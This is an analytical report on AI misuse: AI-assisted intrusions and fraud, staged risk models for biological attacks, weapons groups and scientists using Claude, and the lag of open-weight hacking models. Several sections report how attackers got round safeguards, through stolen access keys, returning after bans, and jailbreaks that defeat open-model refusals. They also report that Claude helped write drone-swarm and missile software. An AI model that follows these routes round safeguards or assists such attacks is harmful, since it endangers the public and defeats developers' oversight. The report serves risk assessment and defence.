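However, the number of victims is a poor measure of how hard they were to attack. The suspected Russian group targeted ministries, military intelligence and arms makers, which are usually better defended than a party's website. State hackers often need to stay hidden for months, and even GPT-6 Astra was bad at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. States can also protect their hackers from arrest. They use AI too, so they may keep much of their lead. The suspected Russian group had AI agents that rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it.

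The Chinese undergraduates are weaker evidence than they first appear. CyberScoop attributes the search for new software flaws to the two students, but Anthropic describes them as members of a larger group. The group's agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, which is impressive, but the students were hardly novices. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

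Riley notes that none of the intrusions relied on a novel technique. That is true of the general methods, though the French-speaking hacker exploited a previously undocumented flaw in common website software. The cases are good evidence that one person can now do a team's work against ordinary targets, but much weaker evidence that one person can get into places that only states could reach before. None of the hackers used Anthropic's strongest models, so someone who did might be able to do more than these cases suggest if safeguards didn't stop them.

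### What 832 banned accounts were doing

A broader sample looks less dramatic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

| What the account used AI for | Share of accounts |
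|---|---|
| Evading defences | 84% |
| Writing malicious software | 67% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to move through a victim's network. The September cases look different mainly because Anthropic chose notable ones. They are also more recent, and use was already shifting towards the later stages of an attack. From the first half of the year to the second, requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%.

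Skill made little difference to how people used the model. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

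This fits the idea that AI lets unskilled people attempt what only experts used to attempt. But someone who asks for help with 16 techniques may not get them to work, and the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. If the best hackers avoid notice better, or need less help, the study will underestimate how much skill matters.

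The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think better detection may explain part of the increase. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100, although it used only about 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. The group differed from those accounts in having software that linked its agents together, so that one stage of an attack led to the next without a person. Such software is now free to download, so the group's advantage may not last.

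### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) attributes the theft to North Koreans. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Binance's account that the breach began in June with a fake job interview and spread through the company's systems in September and October. The theft then took minutes. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers also used one of Binance's internal AI tools.

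The theft is an especially strong example of how much people can do from a distance. But the security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about it was the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. Fake job interviews, for instance, were already a well-known trick.

Others suspect that the hackers had AI as well. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column published before Binance's findings, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) accepts that this is unconfirmed but considers it likely because the target was so well defended. This argument is weak because skilled teams were breaking into well-defended targets long before they had AI. *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also thinks AI is helping attackers,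 but he was talking about the whole industry.

Segal is probably right that the hackers could have managed without AI. But Binance can't be sure that they did, because it can examine its own systems but not the hackers' computers, where a model might have written code or helped to prepare the interview. If they did use one, it probably only saved them time.

Segal's argument also suggests that a remote attacker can exploit AI without having a model. Companies give AI tools access to many internal systems so that staff can work faster, and an intruder who takes over such a tool gets the same access. It is unclear how much the tool mattered at Binance, because the hackers had other ways to reach engineers' computers. A developer that stops criminals from using its model would not prevent such a takeover, because the victim is the one using the model.

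### Remote jobs under false names

North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of these workers were using Claude to get jobs and then to do them. According to Anthropic, some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without the model. *Anthropic Report Highlights AI Misuse in Cyber Extortion, Fraud and Ransomware* (The Day After AI, 2025) lists the case as employment fraud. The North Korean government had previously spent years training people for this work, which limited how many it could send.

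This is some of the clearest field evidence of expertise compression, because employers paid for the work and apparently found it good enough. But Anthropic inferred the workers' lack of skill from what they asked Claude, and a competent programmer may also ask basic questions to save time.

The fraud itself does not depend on AI. In July 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme brought in over $17 million. It ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before capable chatbots existed.

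AI can help a foreign worker pass the interview and do the job, but the employer still sends a laptop to a physical address. Each address needs a helper, who has to be paid and may be caught.

### What still limits a distant attacker

A remote attacker first needs a way in. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions in Anthropic's report began with login details that had already leaked or been stolen. Without such an opening, more agents may not help. The Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

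Attackers also need access to AI. Developers can ban them, but many come back. The French-speaking hacker ran the whole campaign on access keys stolen from other customers, so those customers paid for the computing and the activity appeared under their names. In another case in Anthropic's report, the operator of a service that gave researchers covert access to Claude returned within days of a ban.

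Automated identity checks are a weaker barrier than they used to be. The same extortionist used automated tools to pass checks at exchanges and online marketplaces, and built up a stock of verified accounts. Checks that involve a live person are harder to pass, which is why the dating-app studio in the previous section paid people to make video calls. Helpers can be deceived, like the Latin American researchers who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. But each additional helper is another person who might talk to the police or realise what they are part of.

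Stealing data or cryptocurrency doesn't guarantee a profit. The extortionist sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, but a victim can refuse to pay. Cryptocurrency thieves have to move the money without anyone tracing or freezing it, and more people look for it when the theft is larger. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, describes efforts to recover the money stolen from Binance.

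Physical work is the firmest limit on what one person can do from a distance. Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that used several copies of Claude as a software team for guided weapons, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group then test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Agents had replaced the programmers, but the group still needed a rocket, a launch site and people willing to be there.

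Attackers also still risk getting caught. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a large automated operation but exposed a server's address and the login details for several of the tools. When an agent does most of the work on an AI company's servers, the company has a record of it, which is how Anthropic could describe these cases in such detail. Attackers who use open-weight models avoid leaving that record, though the victim may still notice the intrusion.

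## Do present capabilities make misuse of future models likely?

Present capabilities make future misuse likely in fraud and hacking, because criminals already use current models for both and better models will probably help them do more. For biological attacks, present capabilities are a reason for concern but a weak basis for a forecast. Much depends on how many steps of an attack a model can't help with, and how hard those steps are.

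### Multiplying the stages

Risk analysts usually divide an attack into stages that must all succeed. The number of successful attacks to expect is then:

expected successes = number of attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage for someone who has completed all the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to both hacking and biological attacks, then multiplies the result by the average harm of a successful attack to get the expected harm.

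Suppose an attack has five stages, and an attacker has a 0.5 chance at each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If AI raises the chance at three of the stages to 0.9, the total becomes 0.9³ × 0.5², or 18%. But if the chance at one of the other two stages is 0.01 instead of 0.5, the same help achieves much less:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
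|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages start at 0.5 | 3.1% | 18% | 5.8 | 151 |
| One stage that AI doesn't help with is 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.36% | 5.8 | 3 |

The ratio is the same because AI multiplies the chance of success at each of three stages by 1.8, which multiplies the overall chance by 5.8 (1.8³) whatever the chances at the other two stages. A trial that covered only those three stages would find the same uplift for both attacks, although AI adds 50 times as many successes to one as to the other. Because of the hard stage, the attacker would succeed only 1% of the time even if AI made the other four stages certain.

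An attacker may have several ways through a hard stage, however. Anterola and colleagues point out that this is true of obtaining and delivering biological material, so treating either as a single obstacle understates the risk. If five independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. In the example, that would raise the success rate with AI from 0.36% to 1.8%. But the attacker would have to be willing to try all five, and each attempt gives suppliers or the police another chance to notice.

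### What the multiplication leaves out

The formula is exact only if each p is the success rate among people who passed the earlier stages. Analysts often have only an average success rate for each stage, and multiplying averages can produce a large error. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of passing each of five stages, while the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives an overall success rate of 3.1%. The true rate is 29.5%, because the skilled half pass all five stages 59% of the time and the others almost never do. Anterola and colleagues therefore want separate biological estimates for each level of expertise, but their hacking model doesn't make this correction.

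AI may also increase the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes in a year. If AI doubled the number of attackers and tripled the attempts each one made, there would be six times as many successes even if nobody became any better at attacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests that help with planning could affect both numbers. It also notes that entirely new kinds of attack are hard to model this way, because nobody attempted them before AI and so there is no earlier number to multiply.

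That paper also assumes an attacker either passes or fails each stage. A real attacker can often try again, and three independent tries at a stage, each with a 50% chance of success, give an 87.5% chance of passing. Attacks that partly fail can still do damage, and skilled attackers may do more damage when they succeed. Anterola and colleagues keep the harm per success fixed in their main hacking estimate, so it omits any help AI gives in choosing a more valuable target.

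Attackers also react to defences. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a review by the US National Academies, concluded that probability trees alone are not enough to model terrorism. If better screening closes one route, a determined group may switch to another, so the probabilities change as defences improve.

Most of these omissions make the simple product too low. But the estimates for each stage can be too high, especially when they come from volunteers who had a legal supply of materials and no reason to hide.

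### Why better models could matter more

The clearest reason for concern is that the time horizons of the best models have been doubling every few months in software and hacking, so next year's models may do well at a stage that today's models barely help with.

The effect of AI help also compounds across stages. In the five-stage example, raising three stages from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the success rate by 5.8, but raising all five multiplies it by 19. Hacking agents already help with most stages of an attack. In biology, Anterola and colleagues expect design software and laboratory automation to turn some physical obstacles into information problems, which AI can help solve. They cite systems that plan gene-editing experiments and assist people at the bench, but none of these systems has demonstrated a complete attack.

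Better models could also increase the number of people capable of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the effect for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps them produce workable attack plans. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave a similar median estimate, a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

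Righetti's estimate of the chance with AI is very uncertain. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals his central estimate without AI. There is no evidence yet that any model meets his condition. The results of the laboratory trial he later helped run make it unlikely that models from mid-2025 would produce a ten-point gain, but they leave open whether current models would.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this kind of estimate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also note that forecasters' figures often differ by orders of magnitude. Righetti's range supports this last point, since its ends differ by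 a factor of more than 80. His calculation is still useful for locating disagreements, because anyone who thinks the risk is lower can say which of his assumptions is too high.

### Is the added risk small?

One reply to these concerns is that very few people want to cause mass death. Righetti assumes that among biologists with doctorates who could make a dangerous virus, only about 0.3 in a million would try in a given year. In *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the bioengineer Drew Endy lists a cultural prohibition on biological weapons as an obstacle separate from lack of skill. AI doesn't obviously weaken that prohibition. But some people may never have considered an attack because it seemed impossible, and Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of capable graduates who try.

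Sceptics also argue that AI adds little to what existing tools provide. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tested this argument by applying their marginal-risk framework to two uses of open-weight models. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. But they found clear added harm from fake sexual images of real people. Non-experts could make such images much more easily with the models than with Photoshop, and the images had already hurt people in several cases.

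Later events have weakened the verdict on hacking. It rested partly on there being no known case of criminals using open-weight models to find flaws, and it assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically. AI agents have since broken into many real organisations. Most of the documented cases involved closed models, so they don't directly refute a judgement about open-weight ones, but they show that AI can now add far more to an attack than the older tools did.

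The same has happened with biological knowledge, but not yet with laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the early studies and found that none comparing chatbots with the internet had shown a significant increase in risk. In one, 45 people planned a biological attack on paper, and those with a chatbot produced plans that scored no better. The claim that a search engine provides the same help is out of date for written answers, given the later trials with novices, but it may still be roughly right for laboratory work.

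Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new technology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that this delay gives no protection against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They base their case instead on defence and on the steps an attacker must still take after getting information. A biological attacker still has to obtain materials, access specialised equipment and apply practical know-how, and governments can make each of these harder.

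On hacking, they point to programs that have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were free to everyone, and defenders ended up using them most. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall a period in the early internet when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, so attackers can do a lot of damage even if defenders win in the end.

### Harms that arrived late

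People have expected amateur biological weapons for more than 20 years. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critical review from 2014, quotes a 2003 article predicting that home molecular laboratories were "not far off". A 2008 article described a future in which practically anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. In a 2005 survey that Righetti cites, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in those years, but the mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack that many feared did not happen.

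*Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* argues that terrorists may prefer simple methods to advanced ones, and reports that even virologists who knew the system found it difficult to repeat the first laboratory synthesis of poliovirus. Someone who wants to kill people can usually find an easier way than engineering a virus, so a model that makes engineering one somewhat easier may not change that choice.

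This history is a good reason to distrust predictions of when the harm will come, but it is weaker evidence that the harm will never come. Earlier forecasters assumed that cheaper equipment and published information would be enough, and that amateurs could work out the rest alone. A current model can answer an amateur's follow-up questions, examine a photograph of a failed experiment and do the computer work. Some technologies have also helped attackers as much as people feared. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the wave of terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite.

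Sceptics have made mistaken predictions too. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their predictions about AI's limits in forecasting and persuasion have already proved wrong or soon will. The experiments in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters support the reply on persuasion. They provide little evidence about its other main claim, that biology is the most concrete catastrophic risk.

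### Novices or people with training?

The case for worrying most about novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a country of 300 million has about 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with doctorates would have an average of 0.2. At that rate, a small increase in what novices can do could matter more than a large increase in what experts can do.

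But the advantage of numbers shrinks with each step an attack requires. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model attackers ranging from many weak ones to a few powerful ones, whose chance of success at each step depends on their power. They find that if a biological attack or release occurs, a powerful actor is the likelier source, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If an attack takes fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source.

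A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose there are 100 weak attackers, with a 0.3 chance at each stage, for every strong one with a 0.9 chance:

| | Expected successes, 100 weak attackers | Expected successes, one strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 9 | 0.81 |
| Five stages | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Five stages, AI raises weak attackers to 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.59 |

AI that helps weak attackers with every stage therefore has much the same effect as removing stages. But Sandberg and Nelson also find that the hardest stage is the main limit on an attacker, so AI that leaves one very hard stage untouched does not improve weak attackers' chances.

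Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, believes that there is such a step. He argues that nobody can calculate from a new organism's genes how it will spread among people or animals, so its makers would have to test it in near-real conditions. In his view, only a well-resourced programme could do that, and AI would not help because the missing data lie outside the laboratory. This is a serious objection to fears about new pathogens. It applies much less to copies of known pathogens, which have already spread in nature, although defenders know more about those. Montague's claim that this step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier ones is a judgement, not a measurement. He also presents Sandberg and Nelson's paper as mainly a warning about weak actors, but that is not the paper's main result.

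Trained people are also worth watching because they need less help, so a model will be useful to them before it is useful to a beginner. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may discover the risk years after skilled users began to benefit. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, recruited science graduates, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence scientist. Swiss researchers interviewed for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* knew of no other large-scale misuse of life-science research. States have done more, and *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War. But these cases come from a time when an untrained person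 had almost no chance of succeeding, so they can't show who would attack if that changed.

Righetti's figures suggest that the group to worry about is in between. The last column below multiplies his central estimates, before allowing for attackers who get caught or whose virus fails to spread:

| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, per million able people | Attempts per century by able people |
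|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 1.8 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.6, 13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.2, 4 |

With AI, graduates would make about 70% of the attempts. They far outnumber biologists with PhDs and start with more relevant knowledge than the general public. The result depends heavily on the ten-point gain, which Righetti chose as a warning threshold and did not observe.

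What a model should refuse to discuss also depends on which misusers are the main concern. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, sharing easily discovered facts does little harm, because they probably know them already. But even those facts can be worth withholding if the likely misusers are many and unskilled.

### The scientists and weapons makers who used Claude

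Anthropic's September 2026 report has the most detailed public evidence of how people have used a frontier model in dangerous areas of biology. Its five cases involve trained researchers, not novices. In one, a grant application proposed work at a military institute to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. In another, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two involved research on venoms and toxins, largely with medical aims.

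Claude helped more in some cases than in others. Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with the first application, though the research continued and Claude later helped edit material about it. The bird flu researcher could use only Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. The filters didn't block most of the work on toxins, because they were meant to stop novices from making known weapons and this was new research with possible medical uses.

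Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". When it examined 30 days of use linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that researchers doing risky work want American frontier models enough to get round the blocks on their countries, but they provide almost no evidence about terrorists. Concealment can also be innocent here, since a scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location even to do harmless work.

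The purpose was much clearer in the conventional weapons cases. Anthropic describes six, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group's test rocket apparently failed, but the group was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. A small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. A Chinese researcher built software for planning attacks on air defences, then changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

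The four groups developing weapons already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude helped with the software, one of the stages they still had to complete. They resemble an attacker in the five-stage example whose chances at the other stages are already good, so the same help adds far more successes than it would for someone starting from nothing. None of the cases shows a finished weapon in use. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that did not depend on Claude, so banning its accounts may only have slowed it down.

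Violent individuals have used chatbots too. Las Vegas police said a soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had also consulted an AI chat program. Only the bomber died in each attack. Neither case shows whether a search engine would have served the bomber just as well.

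### How much does the absence of a disaster prove?

Capable chatbots have been widely available for four years, and there is no public record of a mass-casualty biological attack that used one. If the chance of such an attack were p each year, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴, which falls below 5% only when p is above 53%. The record so far is therefore strong evidence only against annual probabilities higher than almost anyone claims.

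Four years without an attack can't show which of the disputed estimates is right. Such a period has a 99.4% chance at Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year and a 96.1% chance at his estimate with AI, 1.0% a year. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should still think them almost equally likely. Ruling out a 1% annual risk with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack, and AI changes every year.

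Failed attempts would be more informative. In the example with one very hard stage, AI raises the success rate to 0.36%, or about 270 failures for every success. If chatbots had led large numbers of people to try, we would expect arrests, poisoned attackers or suspicious orders long before a disaster. The apparent lack of a surge in such cases is some evidence that few people are trying, though we don't know how many attempts go unnoticed. A person who asks a model some questions, finds the work too hard and gives up may never come to public attention.

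We can infer much more from an absence of evidence when a crime is frequent. Many fraudsters use AI, so it probably gives them some advantage, but reported losses have risen by much less than we would have expected if it made every fraudster ten times as productive.

### Four kinds of misuse compared

| Misuse | What models already do | What the attacker still needs | Can past cases check an estimate? |
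|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Most of the conversation | Targets, and a way to move the money | Yes, though victims often can't tell whether AI was involved |
| Hacking | Much of the attack, and in some tests all of it | A way in, and a way to profit without getting caught | Yes |
| Propaganda | Writing, translation and images | An audience that trusts the source | Partly, because reach is visible but changes of opinion usually are not |
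| Biological attack | Answers to questions and help with planning | Materials, laboratory skill and a means of delivery | Hardly at all |

The case for expecting misuse based on present capabilities is strongest for fraud, because so much of fraud is conversation. It is nearly as strong for hacking, at least against poorly defended targets. It is weaker for propaganda, because propagandists seldom lacked text, but it would become stronger if they found a cheap way to hold long conversations with large numbers of voters.

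Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to hacking and biology, and their work shows the contrast between the two most clearly. For hacking, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculated that public access to a model able to complete a full simulated break-in would add about $68 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the added cost comes from common crimes such as phishing, and they assumed that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the added cost would fall to about $31 billion.

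Many of the inputs are guesses, and Anterola and colleagues are confident only that the added harm would exceed $1 billion a year. Even so, insurers' claims, police reports and surveys of victims could show whether $68 billion is far too high. They chose not to calculate a total for biology. The number of sophisticated attacks is close to zero, nobody has observed a complete success rate, and the harm per attack is hypothetical, so there are no records with which to correct a mistaken estimate.

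An engineered epidemic is potentially the largest harm and also the hardest to infer from present capabilities. Righetti's central estimate is that one would kill 2.5 million people if it took hold. In his model, raising the annual chance of such an epidemic by less than one percentage point therefore adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, even though nobody would die in about 99 years out of 100.

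## How much time do safeguards and defenders have?

For hacking, safeguards and defenders have recently had about four to seven months between a closed model's release and the appearance of an equally capable open-weight model. Defenders can use that time to find and fix software flaws, but no equivalent fix exists for people's susceptibility to persuasion or infection.

### Why access matters as much as ability

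The same hacking ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because the developer can't monitor the model's users or withdraw it once it's released. This is why AISI describes the open release of a highly capable hacking model as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Open models also have benefits, some of them for security. An organisation can run one without sending confidential data to another company, and the supplier can't change or discontinue it.

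Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Most users have to rent hardware or go through a hosting company, which could in principle watch for misuse. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

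### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. These are the main estimates for 2026:

| Open-weight model | Level it matches | Test | Lag |
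|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Closed frontier of early 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
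| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | AISI's newer simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, makes the GLM models and is known abroad as Z.ai. The estimate for GLM-5.3 comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

In July the gap seemed as if it might soon widen. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

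Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, caught up quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while open models have become more capable. The new networks have basic protections such as real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Neither model finished Zero Energy, the hardest network.

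Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so one of these models could be much better than the other. It is clearer that a publicly downloadable model now sometimes completes such an attack.

### Cheap enough to keep trying

A full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices apply whether or not the attack works. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

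AISI also compared costs for two models at a time, on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so on tasks DeepSeek's model can solve, an attacker could run it about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). If failed attempts cost the same and three in ten succeed, an attacker would spend about $140 per success. At these prices, computing costs will deter very few criminals.

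### What the lag means for an ability that is new today

Both of OpenAI's Astra models can take over Zero Energy, and AISI was testing the first of them by late September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one that can do the same would appear between late January and late April 2027.

That is a rough projection from a handful of models. AISI warns that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps by closed ones. The lag also depends on how Chinese companies train their models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training one model on another's output, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. If a closed model refuses to write attacks, models trained on its output have few examples to learn from, so better safeguards on closed models might slow open ones down too.

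Comparisons of general ability are consistent with this idea. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier in general ability, which is shorter than any of the hacking lags in the table. This is only weak evidence, because the tests differ so much.

Companies may also hold models back or struggle to get enough chips, either of which could lengthen the lag. But a thief who stole the weights of a closed model would end the lag for that model immediately.

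Even if the lag holds, attacks will still happen during it. Most of the hackers described in earlier sections used closed models. The lag is how long it takes people to get similar abilities without a developer watching, and they can then keep those abilities for good.

### What have safeguards stopped?

Refusals, filters and account bans on closed models seem to stop many casual attempts but not every determined one. Half of the participants with AI in RAND's hacking trial met refusals, while most novices in the biology trial reported no difficulty. Some banned hackers returned within days.

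Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never defeated Claude's. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Zhipu AI, GLM-5.3's developer, but government tests of other open models also suggest weak safeguards. Safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks.

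Claude's success against simple techniques doesn't mean that its safeguards, or any others, would resist experts. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that can defeat even the best-defended systems. After such a discovery, the developer of a closed model can repair the filter for everyone at once.

An open model's refusals are much less durable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted some attempts to bypass its safeguards better than other Chinese open-weight models did, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it performs in such tests. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could use GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026), which is evidence of interest but not of successful attacks.

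### Keeping the strongest models for trusted users

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. These organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues.

Rivals soon reduced this head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers similar in kind to Mythos Preview, followed in August. Epoch AI's index places it somewhat lower, at the level of closed models from before Mythos Preview.

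Anthropic's newest model comes in two versions that use the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets defenders do work that the public version might block, but Anthropic has to judge which applicants to trust.

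The misuse cases Anthropic published in September offer some support for restricting access to the strongest models. None of the hackers used its strongest models, and the extortionist who tried to access an unreleased one failed. But the cases come from Anthropic's own records, so they would not include anyone who gained access unnoticed.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu AI temporarily restricted access, releasing the weights only after two weeks of evaluation with approved security partners. Two weeks may be enough to find a few urgent flaws, but it is very little time to fix them and get the fixes to users.

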